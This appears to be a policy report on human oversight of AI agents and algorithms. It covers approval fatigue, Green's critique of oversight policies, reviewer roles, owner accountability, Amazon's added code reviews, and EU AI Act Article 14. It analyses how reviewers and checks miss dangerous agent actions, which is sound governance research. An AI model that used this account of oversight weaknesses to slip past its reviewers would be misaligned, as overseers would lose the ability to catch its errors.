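For some questions, a tester is trying to measure what people want. If a user has thought about it and wants some old photographs deleted, no program could show that the user really wants to keep them. When people want different rules, someone with authority has to choose between them. But a click on "approve" is only evidence of what a person wants, and often poor evidence. Few of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command would have wanted it to run on their own files. Asking users a few important questions clearly respects their wishes more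 than showing them hundreds of prompts.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Giving a person the final decision can make matters worse if others trust that safeguard more than it deserves. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed officials' freedom to override an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies then legitimise flawed algorithms because agencies and vendors can point to the human overseer when anyone objects.

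In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing defendants. The program's maker kept its formula secret. The court relied partly on judges' freedom to disregard the scores, and it required written warnings about the program's limits. These safeguards protect defendants only if judges recognise bad scores and disregard them, but the court didn't require anyone to measure how often they do.

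Green's argument doesn't show that removing the reviewer would help. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses benefits to 10% of applicants and officials correct one in five of those mistakes, leaving 8%. Applicants are better off with the officials than with the algorithm alone. But if the agency abandoned an older process that wrongly refused 5% because it was relying on the officials' checks, the oversight requirement has left applicants worse off. It is hard to measure how often this happens because nobody sees which algorithms an agency would have rejected without the requirement.

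Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. US policy has not clearly moved in that direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

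### What the person is there to do

Whether inconsistency disqualifies a reviewer depends on their role. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a person to take part in an algorithm's decision. The table's last column, added for this report, shows where the evidence about human consistency matters most.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Depends on judging individual cases well? |
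|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or adapt a decision to unusual circumstances | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Yes, in emergencies |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Partly |
| Dignitary | Spare people from having a machine alone decide about them | Partly |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | No |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has responded to concerns about automation | No |
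| Friction | Slow the system down | No |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Help others deal with the system | Mostly no |

These roles can conflict. A reviewer employed to slow an agent down can do that job well by pausing and then approving everything, but will catch no errors. An operator who hasn't chosen between the roles can describe the same reviewer as someone who corrects errors when selling the product and, after an accident, as the person accountable for it.

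Crootof and colleagues also warn against what they call the MABA-MABA trap. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers have used to divide work since the psychologist Paul Fitts published one in 1951. Policymakers fall into the trap when they read in such a list that machines are fast and people understand context, and conclude that adding a person to the machine will combine both strengths.

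People perform differently once they are part of the system. Suppose a check misses 10% of dangerous commands and a reviewer, tested alone, also misses 10%. If their errors were independent, 1% of dangerous commands would get past both. But if the reviewer relaxes because a check is running and misses half of what reaches them, 5% would. In the heart-sound trial, adding a person to a system that was working well lowered accuracy. Combining the two also creates new work, such as handing over control in the middle of a task.

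Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system of people and machines, drawing on rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They don't argue for or against having a person in the loop, and say they generally can't agree about it among themselves.

### Naming an owner

Two proposals from 2026 keep people responsible without having them approve every action. Under what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", the person who deployed an agent answers for what it does. The Next Web reports that this person is still responsible if the agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record when an agent acted on a person's behalf, and investigators can separate the person's decisions from the agent's. Brandwine's reasoning is that people, unlike agents, fear losing their jobs or going to jail.

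Ownership can influence choices that matter more than any single approval, such as how much access the agent gets. But what the owner can lose limits the owner's incentive. Suppose a day's work to narrow the agent's permissions would halve a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $50 million outage, and the owner would be dismissed after an outage and lose $200,000. That day's work saves the company $25,000 on average but is worth only $100 to the owner. A company that wants narrow permissions should therefore require them.

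The Next Web also describes a related proposal from IBM, which called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that relying on humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". The worry is that a company can pass responsibility for its own design decisions to whoever clicked "approve". *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) had described the reverse, in which people shift responsibility by using technology in their decisions to obscure their own part in them.

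In *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, IBM's Slocum (2026) lists questions that a company should be able to answer about any transaction, including who authorised it, which people own the process and whether the agent lost its access afterwards. IBM has a commercial interest in these questions because it sells software for managing this kind of access. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which don't sell such software, also put overall accountability ahead of having a human in the loop, according to Alexander (2026) in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*.

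The person named as an AI system's owner can still become a scapegoat. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends that each AI system have a documented human owner, not a committee, so that responsibility is clear. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) replies that this person may have signed off on a system they didn't design, can't fully inspect and have little power to stop. The title is the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 term for the human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash.

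The objection is strongest when the owner has responsibility without control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures are often outside the human's control and that the law should treat different arrangements differently. A person who can only press "approve" has less influence than one who works with the system throughout. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* would place the burden on the executives and technologists who run the system and design the review. Charlotte Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving legal liability in the same direction. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) points out that the law still has gaps, especially for model developers.

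An automated oversight layer can also serve as an excuse. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, warns that companies can present a governance platform's clean report as proof of responsible deployment. So someone needs to be responsible for the check as well as for the agent. When Anthropic added a second stage to its command check, it accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. Someone can explain and defend that choice, but most users could not do the same for their 200th approval of the day.

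### Amazon's extra reviews

Three months before Brandwine's remarks, Amazon added human review after its retail website suffered several serious outages in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and stopped millions of customers from checking out. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on an internal email and briefing obtained by the Financial Times, reports that Amazon began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes.

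Amazon disputed the extent of AI's role. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code had not caused it. An engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". By that account, a person was already in the loop and accepted the bad advice. A senior colleague would have helped only by knowing that the wiki was out of date or by checking the advice against another source.

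The new rule is consistent with Brandwine's remarks, which were about people asked to approve an agent's actions again and again. A senior engineer can treat reviewing a code change as a task in itself, but this gets harder as AI produces more code. Five half-hour reviews take two and a half hours a day, but 15 would take seven and a half, and the engineer would be tempted to skim. Amazon could check for skimming by planting faulty changes among the real ones.

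### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

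- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

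None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendments into account, also shows full application expected by August 2028.

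Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a level of performance that overseers must meet, such as a maximum miss rate, or require anyone to test them with planted cases. A provider might try to satisfy the clause on over-reliance with a warning and some training, even if overseers still approved nearly everything. A regulator could reply that such oversight isn't "effective", but the article gives no threshold for deciding that.

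Article 15 requires the AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires providers to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. A provider could include the human overseers in that test, but neither article explicitly requires it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has only one numerical requirement, which applies when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work. The second check adds little if both people tend to make the same mistakes, and the article doesn't require evidence of how much it adds.

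Regulators ask for such evidence in other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance recommends that medical device manufacturers observe at least 15 people from each group of intended users operating the finished device in realistic conditions. These tests are meant to find design faults and are too small to measure rare errors. If all 15 people use the device without error, that rules out only error rates above about 18%. A similar test of AI oversight could reveal a confusing stop button, but confirming a very low miss rate would take hundreds of planted cases.
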